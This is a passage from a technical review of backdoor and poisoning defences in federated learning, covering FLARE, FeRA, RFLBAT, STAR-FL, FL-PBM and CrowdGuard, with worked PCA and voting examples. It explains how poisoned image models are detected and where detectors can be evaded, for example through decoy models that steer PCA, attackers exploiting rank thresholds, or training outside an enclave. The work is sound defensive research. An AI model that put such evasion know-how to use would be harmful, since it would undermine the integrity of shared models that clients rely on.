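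Attackers could also exploit the range. Suppose the honest errors lie between 0.001 and 0.003 and an attacker's error is 0.05. The cut-off $\delta$ is about 0.015, and the server rejects the attacker. If a second attacker submits a worse model with an error of 0.40, $\delta$ rises to 0.12. The server then rejects only the second attacker and accepts the first. Ben Ghali and colleagues stress that a single accepted attacker can destroy the model. Their experiments use different attacks in different tests, but do not mix attacks within a round.

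These results do not extend to backdoors. The undefended models in the table fell to between 11% and 18% accuracy, close to guessing among ten digits. A client that can cause this much damage usually submits a model that processes ordinary images very differently from honest clients' models, so its activations are almost certain to be unusual. A backdoored model still makes the usual predictions on ordinary images, and the autoencoder might reconstruct its activations as well as it does an honest model's.

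### Activations that vary too little or too much

The detectors described so far look for models that lie far from the rest. FeRA, the defence proposed in *Defending the Edge* (Obioma, Sun and Mustafa, 2025), first looks for models whose changes in activations vary too little. It is based on the observation that honest clients with diverse data change the global model's activations in many ways, while a client that trains a reliable backdoor changes them more uniformly. In the paper's CIFAR-10 experiments, the variances of the malicious clients' changes along the five main directions were on average 68% lower than those of honest clients.

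The server holds 64 test images. Let $H_i$ be the table of penultimate-layer activations of client $i$'s model, with one row per image, and $H_G$ the same table for the global model. The server calculates the change and two measures of its size:

$$\Delta_i = H_i - H_G, \qquad \sigma_i = \lambda_{\max}\left(\text{Cov}(\Delta_i)\right), \qquad \delta_i = \lVert \Delta_i \rVert_F$$

Here $\sigma_i$ is the variance of the change along the direction in which it varies most between images, and $\delta_i$ is the square root of the sum of all squared changes. If a client's training shifts the activations of all 64 images by the same amount, $\sigma_i$ is zero however large $\delta_i$ is. The server rescales both by the round's median and spread, then combines them with weights of 0.6 and 0.4.

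Two filters use these numbers. The consistency filter flags a client if all of the following hold:

- its combined score is in the lower half of the round;
- the similarity between its weights and the global model's is in the lower half;
- its weights' similarity to those of its closest fellow client is in the top 40%.

The norm-inflation filter is meant to catch attackers who scale up their updates. It flags a client if $\sigma_i$ exceeds the median by more than six times the median absolute deviation. The server multiplies a flagged update by 0.1 instead of dropping it, so an honest client flagged by mistake keeps some influence.

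The consistency filter sets its thresholds by rank, so it can flag honest clients even in a round without attackers. If the three measures were unrelated, it would flag about 10% of the clients in such a round (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4). It can never flag more than about 40% of the clients in a round, and Obioma and colleagues also cap the share of malicious clients at 40% in every round of their main experiments. At the PMR of 45% used in *CrowdGuard*, the filter would inevitably miss some attackers.

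Their standard setting has 100 clients, ten of them malicious, and draws ten for each round. On CIFAR-10 the model first trained for 2,000 clean rounds, and the attack then lasted for 100. With IID data, mean BA over six attacks fell from 92.8% to 2.2%, while MA fell only from 87.8% to 87.4%. With non-IID data and the Neurotoxin attack, which hides the backdoor in weights that honest clients rarely change, the results were:

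| Dirichlet parameter | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BA, no defence | 93.7% | 91.5% | 89.8% |
| BA, FeRA | 1.7% | 1.4% | 1.9% |
| MA, no defence | 88.3% | 87.9% | 87.5% |
| MA, FeRA | 84.1% | 87.2% | 86.9% |

In the first row, the undefended attack worked slightly better as the data became more skewed. This also weakens Ben Ghali and colleagues' reason for setting backdoors aside, which is that backdoors rarely succeed with non-IID data. The defence was less effective at a parameter of 0.1, where mean BA over eight attacks was 7.6% and the worst attack reached 18.7%.

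Obioma and colleagues report BA and MA for these tests but not TPR or TNR, so it is hard to tell why the defence works. With ten malicious clients out of 100, about 60% of the rounds that include any attackers have exactly one. The filter flags a lone attacker only if its weights are unusually close to those of some honest client, because there is no other attacker for it to resemble. The low BA might come from accurate flags, from nine honest clients diluting a lone attacker's update, or from both.

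The two filters catch different attacks. Against the Anticipate attack, which adds variance, the consistency filter alone left BA at 95.5%, and adding the norm-inflation filter reduced it to 1.8%. A client can still pass both filters if its combined score is above the median and its $\sigma_i$ stays below the upper limit.

### Encoders trained without labels

Some federated systems have no output layer to inspect, because clients train only an encoder and someone adds a classifier later. The clients train the encoder on unlabelled images, typically by teaching it to produce similar activations, called embeddings, for altered versions of the same image. A backdoor makes the encoder give triggered images embeddings similar to those of the attacker's chosen class, so the classifier assigns them to that class.

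*EmInspector* (2024) detects backdoored encoders by comparing the embeddings that different clients' encoders produce for the same image. The server runs the encoders on a few inspection images, for example ten from CIFAR-100. These images don't need labels or the same distribution as the clients' data. Embeddings of the same image from different backdoored encoders tend to be close together, so the server treats unusual similarity between clients as a sign of an attack.

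This is the opposite of the rule in *FLARE*, which places more trust in clients that are close to others. The observations behind the two rules can both be true, because poisoned models may resemble one another, which *FedGrad* relies on, and still lie far from the honest ones. Zhang and colleagues also found some similarity between malicious clients, but the honest clients in their tests, whose data was IID or only mildly skewed, formed a tighter group. If honest clients hold very different data, they may be spread so widely that the attackers form the densest group. Trusting dense groups could then favour the attackers, but treating density as suspicious could penalise honest clients who happen to have similar data.

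### Does the server have suitable data?

The objection in *CrowdGuard* that a server cannot realistically hold suitable data weighs more heavily on some of these methods than on others:

| Method | Test data | Labels needed | Attacks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLARE, Wang and colleagues | About 10 examples from trusted clients | No | Backdoors and sabotage |
| Output comparison, Zhang and colleagues | 100 examples per label | Yes | Backdoors and label flipping |
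| FedCLEAN, Ben Ghali and colleagues | 250 examples | Yes | Sabotage |
| FeRA, Obioma and colleagues | 64 examples | No | Backdoors |
| EmInspector | About 10 images | No | Backdoors in encoders |

A company that wants to train an image classifier can easily collect ten or even 250 examples, but it is harder to ensure that they resemble the clients' data. The output comparison, FedCLEAN and FeRA all took their examples from the benchmark's test set, which has the same distribution as the clients' combined data. A hospital network or a keyboard company may have no such set.

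Obioma and colleagues tested a mismatch by using CIFAR-100 images to inspect models trained on CIFAR-10. With 64 images, BA rose from 1.4% to 3.6% and MA fell from 87.3% to 84.5%. With 128 images, BA was 2.6%. The defence therefore tolerates some mismatch, but the test was fairly easy. Both datasets consist of small colour photographs of everyday objects and animals, so a network trained on one probably responds sensibly to the other. Medical scans from a different machine, or text in another language, would be a harder test.

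The number of examples also matters. In the same experiment with matching data, halving the set to 32 images raised BA from 1.4% to 3.6%, as much as switching to CIFAR-100 did. Zhang and colleagues also found that detection improved with more examples before levelling off. With ten examples from CIFAR-10, one per class, a backdoor that affects only some kinds of car might not change the activations for the only car in the set.

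### Can an attacker leave the inspected layer alone?

An attacker could try to build the backdoor in a layer whose activations the server does not inspect, most simply by training only the output layer. The penultimate-layer activations are then identical to the global model's on every input, with or without the trigger, so the backdoor must rely on features the network already has. This might work for a trigger such as a striped wall, if the network already detects stripes, but probably not for an arbitrary pattern of pixels.

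*FLARE* could not distinguish such a model from an honest one that barely changed the layer. FeRA would find no variance in the activations, which counts as suspicious. But the model's other weights would also be unchanged, so it would be unusually similar to the global model, and the consistency filter flags only clients with low similarity. *DeepSight* and the comparison of outputs by Zhang and colleagues would have a better chance of detecting the model, because both look at what the output layer does.

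In an extended version of *FLARE* published in 2025, Wang, Zhang and colleagues also tested deep layers other than the one used in the original paper and found that they contain important information for detecting poisoned models. If several layers contain signs of poisoning, the server could read one that the attacker does not expect. The extended version also adds a case study on YOLO, which locates objects in images in real time.

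The choice still affects how well the defence works. Obioma and colleagues compared layers of ResNet-18 against Neurotoxin with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5:

| Activations used | BA | MA |
|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | 1.4% | 87.2% |
| Middle layer | 10.6% | 90.9% |
| Early, middle and penultimate layers joined together | 92.8% | 91.5% |

Adding layers made the defence useless. Obioma and colleagues explain that the joined activations have so many dimensions that the variance caused by the backdoor is lost among the differences between honest clients. Their statistic, $\sigma_i$, makes this worse because it measures only the direction of greatest variance, which may come entirely from a layer that the backdoor hardly affects. A defence can avoid this by comparing each layer separately, as *CrowdGuard* does, which also leaves no unexamined layer where an attacker could hide the backdoor.

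## What does principal component analysis add, and what can it hide?

A server that runs 64 test images through ResNet-18 gets 32,768 penultimate-layer activations for each model, but a round may have only 20 models. Common statistical tests need one number per model, and a plot can show two or three. Principal component analysis (PCA) produces these few numbers by keeping the directions in which the models differ most. This helps if the backdoor causes the largest differences. FeRA failed when it joined several layers together, which suggests that other differences between models are sometimes larger.

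### How PCA reduces each model to a few numbers

The server starts with a table that has $n$ rows, one for each client's model, and one column for each activation or other feature. If $x_i$ is the row for model $i$, the calculation has three steps:

1. Centre the columns by subtracting the mean row $\bar{x}$ from every row.
2. Find the direction $v_1$, of length one, along which the centred rows vary most.
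3. Project each row onto that direction, which gives model $i$ the score $z_i$.

In symbols,

$$v_1 = \arg\max_{\lVert v \rVert = 1} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(v \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})\right)^2, \qquad z_i = v_1 \cdot (x_i - \bar{x})$$

The solution comes from the covariance matrix $C$, which records how the columns vary together:

$$C = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i - \bar{x})(x_i - \bar{x})^\top, \qquad C v_k = \lambda_k v_k$$

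The directions $v_k$ are the eigenvectors of $C$, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_k$ is the variance of the scores along its direction. The first component has the largest eigenvalue, and each later component is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. Component $k$ explains a share $\lambda_k / \sum_j \lambda_j$ of the total variance.

With $n$ models there are at most $n-1$ components, because the centred rows add up to zero, so the last row is determined by the others. Twenty models therefore have at most 19 components, however many activations the server records. Keeping all 19 preserves every distance between the models exactly, so reducing each model's 32,768 numbers to 19 loses no information about how the models differ. The server loses some of that information when it discards most of the 19 components.

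The sign of a component is arbitrary, since $-v_1$ captures as much variance as $v_1$. A poisoned model might score +3 in one run and −3 in another, so a defence has to treat high and low scores alike, for example by measuring how far each score lies from the median.

The result also depends on the units. A column with large numbers can dominate the first component even if it has nothing to do with the backdoor. Dividing each column by its standard deviation prevents this, but then a column of pure noise counts as much as an informative one.

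### When honest clients differ more than the attacker does

Suppose a round has five models and the server records two features for each. The first feature depends on whether the client's photographs show mostly vehicles or mostly animals, and the second changes if the model has a backdoor.

| Model | Features | First component | Second component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, vehicles | (5, 0) | 5 | −0.4 |
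| Honest, vehicles | (5, 0) | 5 | −0.4 |
| Honest, animals | (−5, 0) | −5 | −0.4 |
| Honest, animals | (−5, 0) | −5 | −0.4 |
| Poisoned | (0, 2) | 0 | 1.6 |

The mean row is (0, 0.4). The variance is 20 along the first feature and 0.64 along the second, and the two features are uncorrelated, so the first component is the first feature. It explains 96.9% of the variance and is unrelated to the backdoor. The poisoned model gets the median score on this component, so a test that takes the median as the normal value would rate it the most normal of the five, even though the other four are honest.

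A test for isolated models could still flag the poisoned model, because no other model scores near zero. But if a sixth client is honest and has an even mix of vehicles and animals, its model lies at (0, 0) and also scores exactly zero. No test that uses only the first component can then distinguish the two models, although the second component still separates them.

How far a backdoor has to move the models to dominate the first component depends on the PMR. Suppose the honest models vary with standard deviation $\sigma$ along one direction, and the poisoned models, all alike, lie at a distance $d$ from the honest average at right angles to it. The backdoor determines the first component only if

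$$d > \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{\text{PMR}}}$$

In the five-model example, $\sigma$ is 5 and the PMR is 20%, so the poisoned model would have to lie more than 11.2 from the honest average instead of 2. The required distance grows as the PMR falls, from about 1.5 standard deviations at 45% to 3.2 at 10% and 10 at 1%. The separation condition for spectral signatures depends on the share of poisoned examples in the same way.

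As the clients' data differ more, $\sigma$ grows and the first component becomes more likely to describe what the honest clients photograph. Tabassum and Wu (2026), whose defence *STAR-FL* applies PCA to output-layer updates, report that honest updates vary more than poisoned ones, as *FedGrad* also assumes. They use this difference to recognise the attackers, but it also means much of the variance PCA preserves may come from honest clients.

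An attacker can also submit a decoy model to control where a component points. Suppose four honest models lie at (0, 0), two poisoned ones at (3, 0), and a decoy at (0, 100). The first component points almost exactly at the decoy, so the scores of the honest and poisoned models differ by only 0.03, although the models are 3 apart. Removing the decoy afterwards doesn't help unless the server repeats the PCA without it. If the server keeps two components, the attacker needs two decoys in different directions.

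### One output neuron over many rounds

Some defences avoid irrelevant variation by choosing which columns to keep before applying PCA. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (Tolpegin, Truex and colleagues, 2020) does this for label flipping, in which attackers relabel examples of a source class. The server keeps only the parameters attached to that class's output neuron, collects them over many rounds, standardises the columns, reduces each update to two components and plots the results.

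This attack can greatly reduce accuracy on one class with little effect on overall accuracy. With 40% of clients malicious, overall accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell only from 78.3% to 74.4%, but the model no longer recognised any images of the source class. The tests of the defence used lower shares, from 2% to 20% of 50 clients. Five clients trained on IID data in each round, and each plot covered rounds 10 to 200, so it shows about 950 updates. With a single malicious client, only about 19 of these would be poisoned.

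Tolpegin and colleagues report that the malicious updates formed a visibly separate cluster in every plot, on both CIFAR-10 and Fashion-MNIST, but they give no detection rate. Their algorithm ends by drawing the plot. The published plots mark the malicious updates in a different colour, which a server couldn't do. To block clients automatically, the server would need a rule for finding the clusters and deciding which one is malicious.

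Combining rounds gives PCA many more rows than a single round would, but the model changes as it learns. Tolpegin and colleagues note that the clusters stayed distinct despite this drift. This is probably because their formula subtracts the new global model, which is the average of the round's local models, from each local model. The subtraction removes the movement that round's clients share and leaves only their differences.

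Even if a server has to wait for enough updates to identify malicious clients, it can still undo most of the harm by excluding them, at least for label flipping. When the attackers stopped after round 75, the global model recovered quickly and usually ended with about the same accuracy on the source class as a model that nobody had attacked.

Jebreel and colleagues object that the server must know the source class or try every class, and that the tests covered only IID data and simple networks. With ten classes, trying them all takes ten separate analyses, and if each has some chance of producing a spurious cluster, honest clients face that risk ten times.

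### Whole updates in two dimensions

Wang, Zhai and colleagues (2022), in *RFLBAT*, apply PCA to the entire update, so the server needs neither test data nor a suspected class. In each round it follows these steps:

1. Turn every update into one long list of numbers and reduce it to two components.
2. Add up each client's distances to all the others in this plane, and remove clients whose total is more than ten times the median.
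3. Group the remaining clients with k-means.
4. Return to the full updates and measure how similar in direction those within each group are.
5. Keep the group with the least similarity, remove outliers again with a stricter limit of four, and average the rest.

The choice in step 5 relies on the same similarity between attackers. It does not require an honest majority, so Wang and colleagues could test cases in which most clients were malicious. They used 100 clients and a PDR of 50%. The table gives BA, followed by MA:

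| Malicious clients | 10% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.6% / 91.9% | 0.6% / 91.9% | 0.5% / 91.8% |
| MNIST, non-IID | 1.1% / 90.4% | 0.7% / 90.3% | 0.6% / 86.3% |
| FEMNIST, non-IID | 1.2% / 76.7% | 0.9% / 76.9% | 1.4% / 75.6% |
| Amazon reviews, IID | 4.6% / 45.1% | 5.0% / 44.8% | 1.5% / 44.4% |
| Amazon reviews, non-IID | not reported | not reported | 11.8% / 45.5% |

The four other defences in the comparison had a BA of almost 100% in every test with 90% malicious clients. RFLBAT's loss of accuracy is clearest on non-IID MNIST, where its MA at that level was 86.3%, compared with 89% to 91% for the others. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the selected group containing only some of the honest clients. They also found that the defence performed worst at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.1, the most skewed setting they tried, because the honest updates scattered over more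 groups.

These results are less informative about hidden layers than they look, because the MNIST model is a logistic regression with 7,850 parameters and no hidden layer. A PDR of 50% also makes the updates conspicuous. Every experiment included attackers, so the results don't show what happens in a clean round, when k-means still divides the clients and the server still keeps only one group. The paper doesn't report TPR or TNR, or explain how the server chooses the number of groups.

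A test with a distributed backdoor shows how much the separation depends on the size of the update. Forty of the 100 clients each trained on one of four parts of a trigger, and they either submitted their updates unchanged or multiplied them by 100:

| Dataset | BA, unscaled | BA, scaled by 100 | MA, unscaled | MA, scaled by 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.8% | 0.7% | 89.1% | 90.2% |
| FEMNIST | 4.1% | 2.4% | 66.1% | 68.6% |
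| Amazon reviews | 5.1% | 3.2% | 41.8% | 43.3% |

The more aggressive attack did slightly worse on every dataset. In the PCA plot for MNIST, the scaled poisoned updates lie far from the honest ones, which appear as a single point. Without scaling, the honest updates are scattered and the poisoned ones lie very close to them. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a few poisoned updates then end up in the selected group. Their claim that PCA clearly separates the two kinds of update therefore holds mainly when the attackers send large updates. Jebreel and colleagues make the related point that label flipping becomes harder to see as the number of parameters grows, because it then changes the update relatively little.

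Tabassum and Wu use a similar procedure on the output layer alone. They reduce each client's update to two components, form two clusters with k-means, and suspect the cluster whose members point in more similar directions. They chose this rule because the smaller cluster is not always the malicious one. But unlike RFLBAT, they measure the directions after PCA, so the rule still tends to select the smaller cluster. PCA centres the data, which puts the average of all clients at the origin. If a round has eight honest clients and two malicious ones in separate clusters, the malicious cluster's centre is four times as far from the origin as the honest cluster's. Its members therefore lie in nearly the same direction from the origin, even if they are as spread out as the honest ones.

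STAR-FL also compares each client's update with a running average of its earlier ones, to catch attackers who poison only some rounds. According to the paper's text, the server removes a client only if it fails both checks, which would limit the harm from a bad clustering. In the pseudocode, however, the server removes any client that fails either check.

### Training images before they reach a model

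PCA can also filter a client's data before training. *FL-PBM* (Wehbi, Arisdakessian and colleagues, 2026) runs this filter on the client's device, inside a secure enclave. Each row of the table is now a training image, and the client processes each class separately. It first adds a harmless mark to all images of the class as a common baseline, which it removes later. It then reduces each image to two components, fits a mixture of two bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions to split the images into two clusters, and treats the larger one as clean.

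The client accepts this split only if the clusters are far apart. The silhouette score compares an image's average distance $a$ to its own cluster with its average distance $b$ to the other:

$$\psi = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

The average over all images must exceed 0.9, so an image is typically more than ten times as far from the other cluster as from its own. The client removes the suspicious images and applies PCA to them again to locate the trigger. If they share a pattern, the pixels with the largest weights in the first component should show where it is. The client then blurs these pixels in the remaining images that lie closest to the removed cluster.

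The experiments used ten classes each from a German and a Belgian collection of traffic signs. In each round 30% of the selected clients were malicious, and they poisoned between 30% and 70% of their source-class images with a small, half-transparent triangle. Without a defence, BA was often between 90% and 100%. By the end of the 200 rounds, Wehbi and colleagues report these approximate figures for their method:

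| Dataset and data split | BA, one trigger | BA, several triggers | MA, one trigger | MA, several triggers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German signs, IID | 5% | below 5% | above 93% | above 93% |
| German signs, non-IID | 0% | near 0% | 90% | above 86% |
| Belgian signs, IID | 0% | near 0% | above 97% (at round 100) | above 96% |
| Belgian signs, non-IID | 0% | near 0% | 89% | 86% |

The low BA is surprising because this method applies PCA directly to images, and activation clustering and spectral signatures both failed on raw pixels. Wehbi and colleagues cite spectral signatures as a reason to expect a separation, but those signatures are computed from a trained network's activations. Traffic signs may be an easy case because all signs of one class share a design, so a relabelled sign of another class could stand out even without a triangle on it. The same filter might struggle with CIFAR-10,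 where two photographs of birds can differ more than a photograph of a bird and one of an aeroplane.

The assumption that the larger cluster is clean can also fail. In the non-IID tests with German signs, a client held between 100 and 200 images per class. If it relabelled 70% of a class with 200 images, it would add 140 poisoned images to a target class that might contain only 100 real ones. The filter would then delete the real images. A malicious client could also clean its data in the enclave and then train on the original data outside it, so training would have to happen in the enclave too.

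### How many components to keep

These methods differ in what they give to PCA and in what they do with the scores:

| Defence | One row of the table | Components | What decides afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tolpegin and colleagues | A client's update to one output neuron in one round | 2 | A person looks at the plot |
| RFLBAT | A client's whole update | 2 | k-means, then the similarity of the full updates |
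| STAR-FL | A client's output-layer update | 2 | k-means, then the similarity of the reduced updates and the client's history |
| CrowdGuard | Activation-based scores for one model, by layer and label | 1 | Significance tests, then clustering |
| FL-PBM | One training image | 2 | A mixture of two Gaussian distributions |

Two components are easy to plot, but nothing about backdoors makes two the right number. In an appendix to *CrowdGuard*, Rieger and colleagues argue for just one. In their experiments, the first component always explained more than 65% of the variance, and usually more than 80%, while the second added little. They also say a single component is quicker to compute and easier to interpret. Their significance tests work only on one-dimensional data, so using more components would require a different method, such as clustering.

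The argument about the tests is a good practical reason, but the one about variance is weak, because explained variance measures how much of the difference between models a component preserves, whatever caused that difference. In the five-model example, the first component explains 96.9% of the variance, well above the figures in *CrowdGuard*, but does not show the backdoor at all. The common rule of keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance would discard the component that reveals the poisoned model. Detection rates for two or more components would be better evidence, but the appendix gives none.

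*CrowdGuard*'s high detection rates suggest that its first component usually captured the backdoor. This is more likely because its activation-based scores are designed to exaggerate differences between poisoned and honest models before PCA. It also repeats the PCA after removing suspicious models, so an obvious attacker can't keep hiding the others. But it stops as soon as its tests find nothing suspicious. If differences among honest models dominate the first component and the tests accept them as normal, the server never examines the second component.

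Adding a fixed number of components doesn't solve the problem either. If the honest clients form $g$ groups with different data, the differences between the groups can take up $g-1$ directions. The two groups in the example differ along one direction, but ten clients with a different class each can differ along nine, and a weak backdoor might appear only in the tenth component. Keeping every component would include the backdoor, but also all the noise that PCA was supposed to remove.

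No study seems to compare one of these detectors with and without PCA, or with another reduction in its place. The closest evidence is the comparison of RFLBAT with Multi-Krum, an older filter that measures distances between full updates and must be given the number of attackers. With 10% malicious clients on non-IID MNIST, Multi-Krum had a BA of 0.8% and an MA of 91.6%, slightly better than RFLBAT's 1.1% and 90.4%. On FEMNIST, with the same share of attackers, Multi-Krum failed, with a BA of 98.8%. Because the two methods also differ in how they select clients, neither result shows what PCA contributed.

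It would be easy to test directly whether the reduction helps RFLBAT by increasing the number of components from 2 to 99. RFLBAT has 100 clients, so 99 components would give the same distances as the full updates.

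## How does checking every hidden layer on clients' own data work?

Rieger and colleagues first posted *CrowdGuard* in October 2022 under the title *Close the Gate*. Every client that trains in a round also acts as a validation client, and the round has four stages:

1. The clients train their local models and send them, encrypted, to an enclave on the server.
2. The server's enclave sends all the models to an enclave on each client's machine.
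3. Each client's enclave runs the models on that client's data, compares their activations at every layer, and votes to accept or reject each model.
4. The server combines the votes, drops the rejected models and averages the rest.

### From distances to a score

Let $a_\ell(x, M)$ be the activations of layer $\ell$ when model $M$ receives input $x$. For each of its own examples, client $j$ measures how far every local model $L_i$ has moved from the global model $G$ at that layer:

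$$d_{i,\ell}(x) = \text{dist}\left(a_\ell(x, L_i),\; a_\ell(x, G)\right)$$

The method does the whole analysis twice, once with the cosine distance and once with the Euclidean distance, because they respond to different changes. If a layer's activations change from (3, 4) to (6, 8), the Euclidean distance is 5 but the cosine distance is zero, since the direction is the same. If they change to (4, 3), the Euclidean distance is about 1.4 and the cosine distance is 0.04.

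As the plain distances do not clearly identify the poisoned models, the client divides each one by the distance of its own model $L_j$ for the same image and layer. It then subtracts one, squares the result while keeping the sign, and averages over $D_{j,y}$, its examples with label $y$. Rieger and colleagues call the result the Hidden Layer Backdoor Inspection Metric:

$$H_{i,\ell,y} = \frac{1}{|D_{j,y}|}\sum_{x \in D_{j,y}} \left(r_{i,\ell}(x) - 1\right)\left|r_{i,\ell}(x) - 1\right|, \qquad r_{i,\ell}(x) = \frac{d_{i,\ell}(x)}{d_{j,\ell}(x)}$$

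For a single image and layer, the calculation might look like this:

| Model | Distance from the global model | Ratio | Ratio minus one | Signed square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The validator's own | 0.10 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Honest | 0.11 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| Poisoned | 0.14 | 1.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Honest, barely changed | 0.06 | 0.6 | −0.4 | −0.16 |

The poisoned model exceeds the validator's distance by four times as much as the first honest model does, and its score is 16 times as high. Without the sign, the poisoned model and the barely changed one would get the same score.

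The client joins the averages for all labels and layers into one row per model. The CIFAR-10 classifier in the experiments has five hidden-layer outputs and an output layer, so a client with examples of all ten labels gets 60 numbers per model, and a client with only one label gets six. Keeping the labels separate helps if a backdoor changes the activations mostly for cars, because an average over all ten labels would dilute the change.

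Dividing by the validator's distances also puts the layers on a common scale. Euclidean distances are typically larger in a layer with thousands of neurons than in one with ten, so without the division the large layer could dominate the PCA that follows. Rieger and colleagues found that the share of variance explained by the first component was on average 10% higher with these ratios than with absolute distances. They also report better detection in edge cases, but the higher explained variance alone does not show that.

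The contrast depends on how far the validator's own model has moved. Suppose it has moved by 0.30, while the other clients' models keep the three largest distances in the table, 0.10, 0.11 and 0.14. Their scores become −0.44, −0.40 and −0.28. The gap between the poisoned model and its nearest honest neighbour is then 2.7 times the gap between the two honest models, compared with 15 times when the validator's own distance is 0.10 and three times in the plain distances. A validator whose model has changed unusually much therefore gains nothing from the transformation.

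Division also makes the average sensitive to images on which the validator's own model has hardly changed. If its distance on one such image is 0.001 and another model's is 0.011, the ratio is 11 and the score is 100. For a client with 256 images of that label, this one image adds 0.39 to the average, more than twice the poisoned model's score in the table. Conversely, a model that moves too far on half the images and too little on the other half can end up with an average near zero.

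### Testing whether any models stand out

The client applies PCA to the rows and keeps only each model's score on the first component. It then has to decide whether the scores of 20 models, say, could all come from honest clients. Since most clients are honest by assumption, Rieger and colleagues treat the median as a benign value and expect honest scores to spread out in the same way above and below it. The client measures every score's distance from the median and compares the two sides with three significance tests:

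- Student's t-test compares their means.
- Levene's test compares their variances.
- The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the shapes of the two distributions.

A test fires if a difference at least this large would occur less than 1% of the time when the two sides follow the same distribution. The client also applies two outlier rules to the scores. One is the box plot rule, which flags scores far outside the middle half of the data, and the other flags scores more than three standard deviations from the mean. If any of the five checks fires, the client splits the scores into two clusters and removes the models in the smaller one. It then repeats the PCA and the checks on the remaining models until no check fires.

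For example, suppose eleven honest models have scores from 0.0 to 1.0 and nine poisoned ones have scores from 5.0 to 5.8, both in steps of 0.1. (PCA would shift the scores to average zero, but this does not affect the checks.) The median is 0.95. Scores below it are 0.5 away on average and scores above it are 4.0 away, so the t-test easily detects a difference. The clustering groups the nine poisoned models together, and the client removes them. The new median is 0.5 and the distances on both sides of it are the same, so the client stops.

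The outlier rules would have missed these nine models, because so many high scores also widen the range that counts as normal. But the rules are useful against a lone attacker. If 19 honest models have scores from 0.0 to 1.8 and one poisoned model has a score of 5.0, the average distances on the two sides are 0.5 and 0.8, and the t-test does not detect the attack, but both outlier rules do. In a round of ten or fewer models, no score can lie more than three standard deviations from the mean, so only the box plot rule can catch a lone attacker that the t-test misses.

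By repeating the procedure, the client can find several groups of poisoned models one after another. In a run with 100 models, 40 of them poisoned, the client removed models three times before the checks found nothing more. In the default setting, with 20 models, nine of them poisoned, it removed models twice.

A client must remove fewer than half of the models. If a removal would exceed this limit, the client restores the surplus models whose scores are closest to the median. With 20 models the limit is nine, which is also the number of attackers in the default experiment. If the client removed one honest model early on, it could then remove at most eight of the nine poisoned ones. Once it has removed all nine, the limit protects the honest models even if the checks would still call for more removals. The printed procedure applies the limit separately to each type of distance and rejects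 a model if either analysis removes it. If each analysis removed nine models and none overlapped, the client would reject 18 of the 20.

#### How often would an honest round fail the tests?

The tests check whether the scores are symmetrical, but honest models can produce asymmetrical scores. A model that has moved half as far as the validator's gets a score of −0.25, and one that has moved twice as far gets +1. Scores can't fall below −1 but have no upper limit, so they stretch further on the upper side even when honest models are spread evenly around the validator's.

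The box plot also causes false alarms. It usually flags points that lie outside the middle half of the data by more than 1.5 times that half's width. In a large sample from a bell curve, this is about 0.7% of the points. At that rate, the client would remove at least one honest model in about 13% of rounds with 20 honest models. Repeating the analysis with the other type of distance adds another chance of removing an honest model.

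Rieger and colleagues set the threshold at 1% instead of the usual 5%, partly to reduce false positives. A lower threshold does this by making the three tests fire less often, so the client removes fewer honest models but also misses more poisoned ones. Rieger and colleagues also write, incorrectly, that lower values make the defence more sensitive and lead it to reject more benign models.

The printed algorithm also differs slightly from the description in that it splits the scores at their mean, which is zero, instead of at their median. This would make little difference in the example with nine poisoned models.

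When all these checks fire, the client running them knows only that some models differ from the others. If four of 20 honest clients have very unusual data, the checks may fire and the client may remove those four. To avoid this, the metric has to react more strongly to backdoors than to unusual data, and only experiments can show whether it does.

### Combining votes when some voters lie

Each validation client sends the server a list with one vote per model, reporting its own model as benign without testing it. The enclave guarantees that the client runs the right program but not that it supplies genuine data, so a malicious client can influence the result by feeding the program manipulated images. Rieger and colleagues therefore assume that malicious clients can submit any votes.

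Plain majority voting decides on each model separately. If nine of 20 clients are malicious and vote to accept everything, all eleven honest clients must vote against a poisoned model to reject it. If one of them misses it, the vote is ten to ten and the model is accepted.

*CrowdGuard* instead chooses one client's complete list of votes. The server first splits the lists into two clusters and keeps the larger one, which should contain the honest clients' lists. It then clusters those lists again and uses the largest group. This second step joins lists only if they are within a distance of 0.5, but two lists that disagree on even one model are at least 1 apart. Each group therefore contains only identical lists, and the server adopts the most common list in the larger cluster.

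Rieger and colleagues compared the full procedure with majority voting and with each clustering step alone. The table gives the TPR when nine of 20 clients are malicious. The TNR was 100% throughout.

| Votes | Majority | First clustering only | Second clustering only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As observed in the default experiment | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Attackers accept everything, one honest client misses one poisoned model | 88.9% | 88.9% | 100% | 100% |
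| Attackers accept everything, two honest clients miss one each | 77.8% | 77.8% | 0% | 100% |
| As observed, but two clients reject one benign model | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| Some attackers accept everything, the others reject everything | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

When two honest clients make a mistake, the nine remaining correct lists are tied with the attackers' nine identical lists. In this case, the second step alone adopted the attackers' list. The first step prevents this by removing the attackers' lists before the server counts.

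The last row shows why the first step needs the second. A list that accepts every model differs from the correct list on nine models, and a list that rejects every model differs on eleven. The two kinds of false list differ on all 20. When the server has to form exactly two clusters, it therefore groups the lists that accept everything with the honest ones. The first step alone accepts a model if any list in the larger cluster does, so it accepts every poisoned model. The second step fixes this because the eleven honest lists outnumber the others in the cluster.

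The procedure relies on honest clients agreeing exactly, so it can still do worse than majority voting if they make different mistakes. Suppose eight attackers submit the correct list except that they accept one poisoned model, and a ninth submits the exact opposite of the correct list. The first step puts the ninth attacker's list in a cluster of its own and leaves the other 19 together. If four honest clients have each wrongly rejected a different honest model, only seven correct lists are identical, so the attackers' eight identical lists outnumber them and the poisoned model is accepted. A majority vote would have rejected it by eleven to nine. Rieger and colleagues say that honest clients rarely vote wrongly, so four different mistakes in one round may be unlikely.

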